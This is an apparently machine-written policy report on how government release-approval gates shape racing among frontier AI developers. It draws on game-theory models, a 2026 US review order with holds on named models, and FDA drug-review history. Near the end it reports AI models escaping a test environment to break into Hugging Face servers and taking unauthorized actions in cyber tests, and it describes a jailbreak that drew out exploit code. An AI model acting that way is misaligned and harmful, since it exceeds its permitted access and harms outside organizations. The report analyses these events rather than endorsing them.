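# How the Timing of Government Release Approval Affects Racing Between Frontier AI Developers

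## How a release gate changes the reward for being first

A release gate is a check that a product must pass before anyone may sell it or make it public. New drugs, medical devices, passenger aircraft and many financial products face one. Frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) mostly did not until 2026, and each developer tested its own models and chose its own launch dates. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on government review of new models. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials are to set a threshold for advanced cyber capabilities. A model above the threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. The order calls the framework voluntary and disclaims any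 licensing requirement, but within weeks the government was in practice deciding when the public could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Such a check exists for safety, but it also changes how developers compete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Racing here means cutting safety work or speeding up development to release before a rival. Whoever controls launch dates also controls how much a developer gains by racing, and some gates let the date depend on rivals' progress. It is not obvious whether such a gate makes developers hurry less or more. AI gates are only months old, so most of the evidence comes from regulators of drugs, devices and investment funds, who have run theirs for much longer.

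### What a regulator can set

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval regulation as requiring companies to demonstrate that a product is safe before regulators let them market it. For AI, it considers gates on training a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and offering access through an API (the online interface that customers pay to use). The last two are release gates. A training gate applies earlier and controls whether the model can be built.

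A regulator running a release gate sets the safety bar (what evidence counts as enough), the approval lag (the time between submitting a product and being free to release it) and, often without meaning to, the approval sequencing (the order in which competing products are approved). Suppose an agency has one review team, each review takes 30 days, and two developers file a day apart. The earlier filer launches on day 30 and the other on day 60, so a one-day difference in filing becomes a 30-day difference in the market without anyone at the agency choosing it.

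A single model can also be released to some users before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper on models that help both attack and defend software, recommends giving defenders early access. Defenders need longer to build and test a patch than attackers need to exploit a flaw, so a timed head start protects them. In the paper's calibration, which rests on estimates elicited from language models, the developer chooses such a pre-release in 80 to 95 percent of draws. The "trusted partners" in the June order look like a version of this, but staging access among users does not determine which developer releases first.

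Developers can race in two ways, and a release gate can curb one without affecting the other. A developer can skip safety work before it submits a model, for instance by running fewer staged attacks on it. It can also move chips and staff into research to finish the model sooner. A reviewer who reads the submission can, at least in principle, notice missing tests. Fast development is much harder to detect, because a model built in eight months may look just like one built in twelve.

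Many gates do not depend on competitors. A competitor-tracking gate has a date, coverage or strictness that depends on what rival developers have ready or have released. It can hold the leader until others are ready. It can cover only models at the state of the art, so that a model slightly behind is released unchecked. The same model may then need a review in May but not in July, because another developer has advanced the state of the art. Or the gate can relax once a rival has released something similar, on the reasoning that blocking a second model with the same dangers protects nobody.

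### Why developers hurry

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of skipping safety work in an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The enmity e measures how much a team loses when another team succeeds first. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

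When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that slightly lowers its safety level s raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity e. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. If all teams can instead see everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e (up to a maximum of 1), so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. The chance of disaster is then 67 percent at full enmity and 42 percent at half.

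Enmity is probably the factor a regulator can influence, because a runner-up that may launch on the same day as the winner loses less by finishing second. But a gate that holds the leader until others are ready also shows every developer roughly how close the others are, and in this model teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress.

Economists had studied a related problem, the timing of technology adoption, since the early 1980s. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, described a trade-off between adopting first, which brings profits at a rival's expense, and waiting, which may let a firm pay less for the technology. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied what happens when firms can respond to each other. If going first is much more profitable than going second, each firm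 tries to preempt the other by planning to adopt just before it. Because each anticipates the other's plan, adoption moves earlier until going first is no more profitable than going second.

More hopefully, the same paper finds that when the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms adopting late is an equilibrium and the best symmetric outcome for them. So a gate might only need to shrink, not eliminate, the first-mover return, which is the extra sales a product earns by reaching the market before its rivals. However, the equal-prize result holds for two firms and does not extend to larger groups, and frontier AI has more than two contenders.

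A large lead can also make a race less intense. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes drive its rivals out of the race, depending on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. A leader whom nobody can catch has time to test. If a regulator holds that leader back until the others catch up, it loses this spare time, and the next round starts as the close contest that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous.

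A developer that has finished a model but not its testing faces a slightly different problem, most like a researcher's decision about when to publish. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop an idea before disclosing it and claiming priority. Waiting improves the work but gives a rival time to publish first. In the model, the more efficient researcher always waits longer than the less efficient one, which suggests that developers struggling to keep up may be more likely to cut corners.

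There is decent evidence that people behave this way. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures in which each entry has objective quality scores. They measured a project's promise by predicting, from the protein's known characteristics, how many citations its structure would attract. Projects at the 90th percentile of promise were 4 percentage points (60 percent) more likely to be in a race for priority than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among federally funded groups that care less about publishing first, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because promising proteins might be harder to work on. In a survey experiment, researchers who believed a project was very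 competitive worked faster and ran fewer quality checks. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment at a cost of about $120,000, but a bad model release may not be so easy to redo.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the most useful recent model of racing by faster development. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research, and a commercial prize depends on when they arrive. The odds of winning depend only on the differences between arrival dates, so the odds would not change if every lab arrived a month earlier. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55 percent, against one third when all three are level. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the baseline race, 12 percent if the prize does not depend on arrival dates, and 6 percent if one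 common rule sets every lab's research share.

Those levels deserve little weight because the 75 percent is an input Gan took from a published scenario. The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule also depends on the order in which Gan makes changes. It is about 91 percent if Gan removes the contest first, but 39 percent if Gan first makes each lab count the full hazard of its own research. Still, the model gives regulators reason not to rely on a higher safety bar alone. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs raise research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent.

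*Racing to the Precipice* does not clearly settle whether the danger itself restrains developers, and more recent theorists disagree with one another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, so players race however large the catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a milder conclusion for two firms that can observe each other. At low risk, firms that start level cannot sustain joint restraint. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk, unconditional racing is no longer stable. Under restraint, the firm behind races, while the leader at some point stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. A release gate that holds back the leader would impose much the same pattern by law.

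Whether the leader slows down depends a good deal on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a leader who slows down against a rival that never will earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing on. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to rule out slowing down. A credible gate could assure the leader that its rival will slow down too.

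### Lead pass-through

In all of these models, how much a developer rushes depends on how large a lead it can gain and what it must give up to gain it. Release gates can be compared by their lead pass-through, which is the number of days of launch lead a developer gains by submitting a model one day earlier. This measure was devised for this report and appears in none of the papers above.

Suppose a week of lead is worth $100m to a developer, and skipping a week of testing costs it $60m in expected losses from lawsuits, withdrawn products and departing customers. It skips the week if pass-through is above 0.6, because the lead it gains is then worth more than $60m.

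With no gate, developers launch when they file, so pass-through is 1. If every developer faces a 30-day review, one that files a week earlier still launches a week earlier, so pass-through is still 1 and the developer still hurries. The same is true of a 300-day review. Gan's contest follows the same logic, since shifting everyone's date by the same amount doesn't change the odds.

Next, suppose reviewers take longer over thin files, and each skipped week of testing adds half a week of review. Filing seven days early now brings the launch forward by only three and a half days. Pass-through is 0.5, so skipping a week of tests earns $50m and costs $60m, and the developer runs the tests. It would skip them if the penalty were less than 2.8 days of review per skipped week. If a developer instead files a week early because it trained its model faster, and has completed every test, reviewers have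 no reason to take longer. Its pass-through is 1, and it will spend up to $100m to gain that week. This gate makes skipping tests unprofitable without reducing the reward for faster development.

Simultaneous approval means clearing several competing products on the same date, regardless of who applied first. Pass-through is 0, so skipping a week of tests gains a developer nothing if it would have met the cut-off comfortably anyway. If it is about to miss the cut-off, saving a single day can let it launch with the others instead of waiting for the next round.

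At the other extreme, a regulator can reward the first filer with a period of exclusive sales, as US law does for some generic drugs. If that period is 26 weeks, at $100m a week, a one-day lead can be worth $2.6bn when two developers are nearly tied. Pass-through on that day is 182. Filing a day sooner is worth nothing to a developer far ahead or far behind. Between these cases, skipping a week of tests is profitable if it raises the chance of filing first by more than about 2.3 percentage points.

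| Gate | Lead pass-through | Gain from skipping a week of tests | Does the developer skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or equal fixed reviews | 1 | $100m | Yes |
| Half a week of extra review per skipped week | 0.5 | $50m | No |
| Simultaneous approval | 0 | Nothing | No |
| One review team, 30 days per product | Up to 30 | Up to about $430m | Yes, in a close race |
| 26 weeks of exclusive sales for the first filer | Up to 182 | Up to $2.6bn | Yes, in a close race |

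### The same sums for gates that track rivals

A gate that holds the leader back until others are ready has a pass-through of 0 for the leader, much like simultaneous approval. The other two designs are less clear-cut.

Some gates could relax once a rival has released something similar. For example, a full review might take 30 days, but only ten once a comparable model is on the market. A developer that files 20 days ahead of its rival launches on day 30. By then the rival has been under review for ten days, so it launches the same day and the lead disappears. A developer that files 40 days ahead keeps 20 days of its lead. Pass-through is therefore 0 for the first 20 days of filing lead and 1 after that, which weakens the incentive to race when developers are close but doesn't change it for a developer that expects to be far ahead.

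That holds if the regulator relaxes the length of review. If it relaxes the safety bar, the follower has more reason to skip tests. Suppose skipping a week of tests now costs the follower only $30m, because customers and courts will hardly blame it for a risk that is already present. The half-week penalty that worked before is no longer enough, because the follower gains $50m by skipping the tests and loses only $30m. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet effect in long races, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others. A safety bar that drops after every release would make this effect part of the rules.

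A gate that covers only state-of-the-art models puts the leading developer at a disadvantage. If the leading model waits 30 days and a slightly weaker one does not wait at all, the wait costs the leader about $430m at the prices above. The leader could avoid review by releasing a weaker version that falls below the threshold, or by waiting until a rival raises the threshold and then launching. Each developer would then prefer to go second. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar preference among firms deciding when to stop developing, rather than when to release. When each learns of the other's stop only after a delay, each wants to stop second, and if the news is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. Holding back a release is less alarming, but developers are still competing over position, and the delay adds no testing.

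### What the sums leave out

The $60m includes only the developer's own expected loss, not harm to everyone else, so a developer that decides to run the tests may still run too few.

The example also ignores that a gate that holds the leader until the laggard is ready lets the laggard decide when the hold ends. Suppose the leader's new model would take $100m a week of business from the laggard. Each week that the laggard is not yet "ready" would then save it $100m, because the leader cannot launch. Some laggards would use the time for careful testing, but others could withhold a finished model. A regulator would need its own measure of readiness, or a maximum length for the hold, to prevent that.

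A developer can also use a model internally while it is under review, including to build the next one. How much this is worth for AI, compared with a drug awaiting approval, is an empirical question, but it is clear enough that internal use rewards faster development. Because it can begin as soon as the model exists, before the developer applies for approval, this reward remains even when pass-through is 0. A developer with no reason left to skip its pre-submission tests may therefore still have good reason to train faster.

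Long reviews could make racing worse. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a fixed lag after building it internally. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can therefore develop at full speed unseen during the lag and keep the lead it builds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the lag is below a certain length. A mandatory review adds to the lag if filings are secret.

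They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to make internal progress visible. But Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the danger. The difference seems to be whether developers choose once or repeatedly. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety, whereas firms that compete repeatedly can deter a rival from speeding up by doing the same in response. AI developers release models every few months, which looks more like the repeated case. If so, a public register of filings would help even if reviews took just as long.

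## The US holds on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in summer 2026

The United States has no such register. Officials began holding back models in June 2026 without written rules. They finished the rules in August, but the White House has not published them. Most public information about the two holds comes from the companies' statements and from unnamed insiders who talked to reporters.

### From the executive order to the July releases

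US officials became concerned in April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. They then spent weeks arguing over how strict the response should be. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft of an executive order would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final version, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, allows up to 30 days.

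The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as covered frontier models, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. Developers may ask whether a model they are still building qualifies, and they may help officials choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage can last, so the full approval lag could be much longer than 30 days.

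Officials had 60 days to design this process. On June 9, one week into that period, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

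Three days later, at 5:21pm on June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, said the company had to shut off both models for everyone in order to comply. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The advocacy group Protect Democracy says in its *Complaint* (2026) against four federal agencies that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

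A report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, prompted the order. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its concerns to the administration. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized on reading the order that the models would have to go offline, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

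OpenAI was already discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration when two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose these customers by sending names to the government and getting feedback.

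Later the same day, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick listed the approved organizations in an annex to his letter and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1, the day after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9.

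### How long each hold lasted

Customers lost access to Fable 5 on the evening of June 12 and got it back on July 1, 19 days later. Reports differ on the length of the hold. Fortune (2026) put it at two weeks and DW at about three. Five senators counted 18 days, from the directive to the lifting of export controls. Axios counted 20, which is right if June 12 and July 1 both count as full days.

The GPT-5.6 hold lasted 13 days, from June 26 to July 9. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on June 26 that the company had planned an open launch for that day.

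| Model | Released or due for release | Hold began | Hold ended | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 (partners only) | June 9 | June 12 | June 26, for an approved list | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | None reported | None reported | None reported |

On the original dates, Fable 5 would have been on the market for 17 days before GPT-5.6 arrived. It was actually available for 11 days before then, three in June and eight in July. The holds shortened Anthropic's lead by six days, the difference between their lengths. Two equal holds would have left the lead at 17 days, just as two equal reviews leave lead pass-through at 1. If officials had held only Fable 5, for the same length of time, OpenAI would have had GPT-5.6 on the market for five days while Fable 5 was unavailable.

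### What the testers asked for

After the directive, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, disagreed. Anthropic then made further fixes and ended up with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

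Anthropic never accepted that the flaw justified a hold. It said every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but a group of outside experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so its side of the technical argument is hard to assess.

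A hold that lasts until a developer fixes a flaw works like the penalty for missing tests in the previous section. It could discourage racing by making skipped tests unprofitable, but only if more testing would have found the flaw. Anthropic had already put Fable 5 through thousands of hours of staged attacks, some of them with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it argues that narrow jailbreaks are probably unavoidable in any current model. If so, a developer can't avoid this kind of hold by testing for another few weeks. It can still respond quickly once someone reports a problem, and administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously.

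CAISI also tested GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman later called the government's technical abilities impressive and said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, but he did not list them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says outside experts would keep attacking the model's safeguards during the limited preview. So at least some of the 13 days went into testing. OpenAI had planned to launch on June 26, so without the hold, any such testing would have happened while the public was already using the model.

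### Whether the government gave permission

The White House says it does not approve model releases. When Axios' *Scoop* of July 7 reported that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how broadly to release their models. The June order's disclaimer on licensing supports this on paper.

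The White House's description is formally accurate for OpenAI, which agreed to a request, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's case. On June 26, Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it no longer needed a license to supply Mythos 5 to the listed organizations, so it had needed one until then. He also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

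OpenAI also agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department took its main rival's best models off the market. The liberal think tank Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this precedent is an implicit threat to every later developer and makes the process voluntary in name only. This is probably the more useful description for questions about incentives, because a developer deciding whether to refuse a request has to consider what the government might do next, and after June 12 a forced withdrawal was a realistic possibility.

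### Whether the timing tracked rivals

On June 26, both companies got permission to serve a limited list of customers, and their general releases came eight days apart. There is no good evidence that this timing was meant to keep the two companies level.

A source told Axios that OpenAI had no insight into Anthropic's talks with the White House, so OpenAI is unlikely to have planned its own negotiations around them. Officials knew about both sets of talks, but the reasons they reportedly gave all concerned safety. According to Fortune (2026), they told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns. Agency heads then gradually accepted the fixes. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested GPT-5.6. Neither these accounts nor the companies' own statements link one company's clearance to the other's.

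A simpler explanation, though an inference, is that the same few offices worked on both models during the same few weeks. CAISI tested both, so GPT-5.6 might have waited in a queue behind Fable 5, but OpenAI was holding daily technical talks with officials before its hold ended. Officials also didn't set a single release date, which they could have done if they had wanted to cancel Anthropic's lead.

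There is better evidence that rivals' progress affected which models the government held. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they were treating other models of that caliber the same way. They were comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's. OpenAI itself reported that the top version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on a test of exploiting software flaws.

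Grok 4.5 was somewhat weaker. SpaceXAI claimed that it beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models but not the largest and latest ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (July 8, 2026). Forkast reported company figures in which Grok 4.5 scored 64.7 percent on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.4 percent for Fable 5 and 58.6 percent for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI published no model card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests. Neither outlet mentions a government hold, though officials could have reviewed or delayed the model without this being reported.

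The comparison with OpenAI's cheaper models is more awkward for the government. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which Grok 4.5 beat on that coding test. On July 8 customers could buy Grok 4.5, but most still could not buy Terra, which OpenAI had announced 12 days earlier. It is unclear whether officials asked OpenAI to hold back Terra and Luna or OpenAI preferred to launch all three together. A coding score is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks. Still, OpenAI, a leading developer, waited while a developer just behind the frontier launched a similar product when it was ready.

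### The unpublished August framework

Officials finished the framework on August 1, as the order required. Three days later, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, but the staff said they would not publish it. Most of what is known about its contents comes from people at those meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably be exempt too.

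Developers can submit a covered model for up to 30 days of government review. Officials from several agencies will share the work, keep the model in a high-security environment, and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. By then a developer may have used the model internally for some time, so the review can delay its release without slowing its development.

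Axios's report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review could change this a little. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a developer could not freely use the submitted model to build the next one for up to a month. The word could also refer to government employees, which would make the limit an ordinary security measure.

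The trusted partners also have an advantage, since they can use a model before their competitors can. The government has not said who they are or how it chooses them. Under the order, developers and officials pick partners together to protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking. That is a reasonable aim for a model that finds software flaws, but early access is commercially valuable to a bank or software company whether or not it uses the model for defense.

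### Why the coverage rule favors the developer just behind

The state-of-the-art condition makes the framework a competitor-tracking gate, because whether a model is held depends on how it compares with competitors' models. Suppose the leading developer submits a model on September 1, and the review and partners-only stage together take 30 days. A rival finishes a slightly weaker model on September 15. If officials decide that the rival's model falls short of the state of the art, the rival can launch it that day, 16 days before the leader's model reaches the market.

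The order alone would not necessarily have this effect. It directs the NSA director to set a threshold for cyber capability, and the director could keep that threshold fixed. A developer just behind would then face the same review as soon as its models reached that level. The framework, as people at the meetings described it, adds a relative test to the absolute one, so a model can drop out of coverage even if its ability to find software flaws hasn't changed.

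The argument that a second model with the same abilities adds little danger, and so need not be reviewed, assumes that both developers have similar safeguards. Fable 5 returned to the market with a classifier that the government had tested, but an unreviewed model of equal ability might have no such protection.

This coverage rule does not discourage the trailing developer from racing, because that developer still gains as much from finishing early and may gain more if the leader is stuck in review. The effect on the leader is harder to predict. A month's delay makes reaching the frontier first less valuable, but a leader that expects the delay may try to finish a month sooner.

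The trailing developer may gain less in sales than in timing. Nolan reports that some people in the industry expect lighter regulation to help companies that are catching up, while others fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. If buyers treat a review as a mark of quality, exemption could hurt the developer's sales. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) points out that companies that officials never briefed may not volunteer for review, because they know too little about it.

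Exempting open models makes less sense on security grounds. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The exemption also covers the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open models come close to the American frontier. The US government would have little power to delay those releases, and a rule that bound only American open developers would put them at a disadvantage. Even so, the exemption lets an American company avoid the framework entirely by publishing its weights.

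### The case for the holds, and the objections

The basic security argument for a short delay is that these models can help attackers, and the delay gives defenders a head start. Events in July strengthened this argument. During internal testing, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent evaluation groups found that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Protect Democracy. The UK's AI Security Institute then recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its own cyber tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off key safeguards for those tests, so the results show what the models can do rather than what ordinary users would see.

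The Hugging Face attack happened inside a developer's own testing program, where a release gate has no effect. It supports government oversight of AI in general more than it supports holding back launches.

Few of the main critics object to government review itself. Anthropic wrote on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI complained that restricted access keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, and it did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default.

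In an August 3 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators argued that companies and allied governments would turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without notice. They noted that one Chinese AI developer's share price roughly doubled after the June directive. They also warned that unpredictable holds might lead developers to delay releases or move resources away from frontier work. The senators meant this as a criticism, but someone worried about racing might welcome such a slowdown if it applied to every developer equally.

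One of the letter's nine questions to the administration was how officials would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities. Treatment has differed so far. Anthropic got a mandatory order and lost 19 days, OpenAI got a request and lost 13, and SpaceXAI reported no delay. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and that under this system a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

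Each difference can be explained without favoritism. Fable 5 was already public when Amazon reported the jailbreak, OpenAI had gone to the administration early, and Grok 4.5 was less capable. There is no direct evidence that officials favored anyone, but neither outsiders nor the developers can rule it out while the criteria remain secret. A company that suspects favoritism has less reason to expect equal treatment if it slows down for safety.

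On September 9, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked President Trump to publish the framework, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation helped lead (ARI, 2026). They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. A White House official had earlier defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified material doesn't have to be broadcast to everyone.

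On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of the participants, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It sued on September 1. The government then handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that they disclosed very little. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

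The secrecy makes it difficult to say whether review has delayed later models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Their launch dates alone don't show whether the developers submitted them for review or how long any review took. In June and July, outsiders could calculate the delays only because Anthropic had already released its model and OpenAI had announced its original launch date. If a developer now submits a model before announcing it, the public may never learn of a hold.

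## US drug and device review: deadlines, and who waits longest

Outsiders can measure approval lags far more easily for drugs than for AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines and medical devices, publishes when companies submitted successful applications and when it approved them. Researchers have used these records to study whether deadlines make reviewers less careful, and whether the first product of its kind waits longer than later ones.

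### How the FDA reviews a new drug

A company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people. It then usually runs three phases of trials, as Stern explains in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014). Phase I has 20 to 80 participants and looks mainly for side effects. Phase II has up to a few hundred and tests whether the drug works. Phase III has several hundred to 3,000, enough to confirm that the drug is safe and effective in different populations and at different doses.

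The company submits the trial results in a new drug application, along with details of the drug's chemistry, manufacturing and labeling. Teams of specialists review the application and may ask for more information before the agency decides. The approval lag starts when the company applies, so it excludes the years of trials.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA usually complained that it took too long to approve drugs, not that it rejected them. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a bargain with the agency, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees so the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would work to deadlines.

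*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the FDA's review deadlines, which run from the date a company submits a new drug. The agency has six months to review a priority drug, meaning one that treats a condition with no satisfactory alternative or improves significantly on existing treatments. For other drugs, the limit was originally 12 months and has been ten since 1997. The FDA is supposed to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten. Once a review runs late, finishing it quickly no longer helps the agency reach that target.

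No law requires the FDA to meet the deadline for any particular drug, but missing too many could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. According to the National Academies, fees made up 42.5 percent of the FDA's drug center budget by 2006, and the center had used its growth largely to shorten reviews.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, credits the fee program with a 50 percent increase in review speed. The Mercatus Center gives an average of 466 days, or about 15 months, for drugs approved after 1999, with a range of 46 to 1,827 days.

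That average is longer than the deadlines because the FDA only has to reach a decision in time, and it can decide to refuse, in which case the company has to do more work and apply again. The risk of refusal discourages weak applications in the same way as the review penalty for missing tests described earlier. At the prices used there, skipping a week of tests earns a net $40m if the FDA approves the drug anyway. If a refusal delays the drug by 26 weeks, which costs $2.6bn, skipping stops being profitable once it raises the chance of refusal by about 1.5 percentage points. A deadline preserves this penalty only if reviewers are willing to refuse applications when they run out of time.

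Deadlines can also give companies more reason to hurry by making the length of a review more predictable. Suppose two companies face independent reviews, each equally likely to take 10, 14 or 18 months. If one files a month before the other, it launches first only two times in three, because its review may take longer than its rival's. If both reviews take exactly ten months, the earlier filer always launches first. Lead pass-through averages 1 in both cases, but a company that mainly wants to be first has more reason to file early in the second.

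### Whether deadlines made drugs less safe

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Of these drugs, 14 percent later received a black-box warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label) or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of other drugs.
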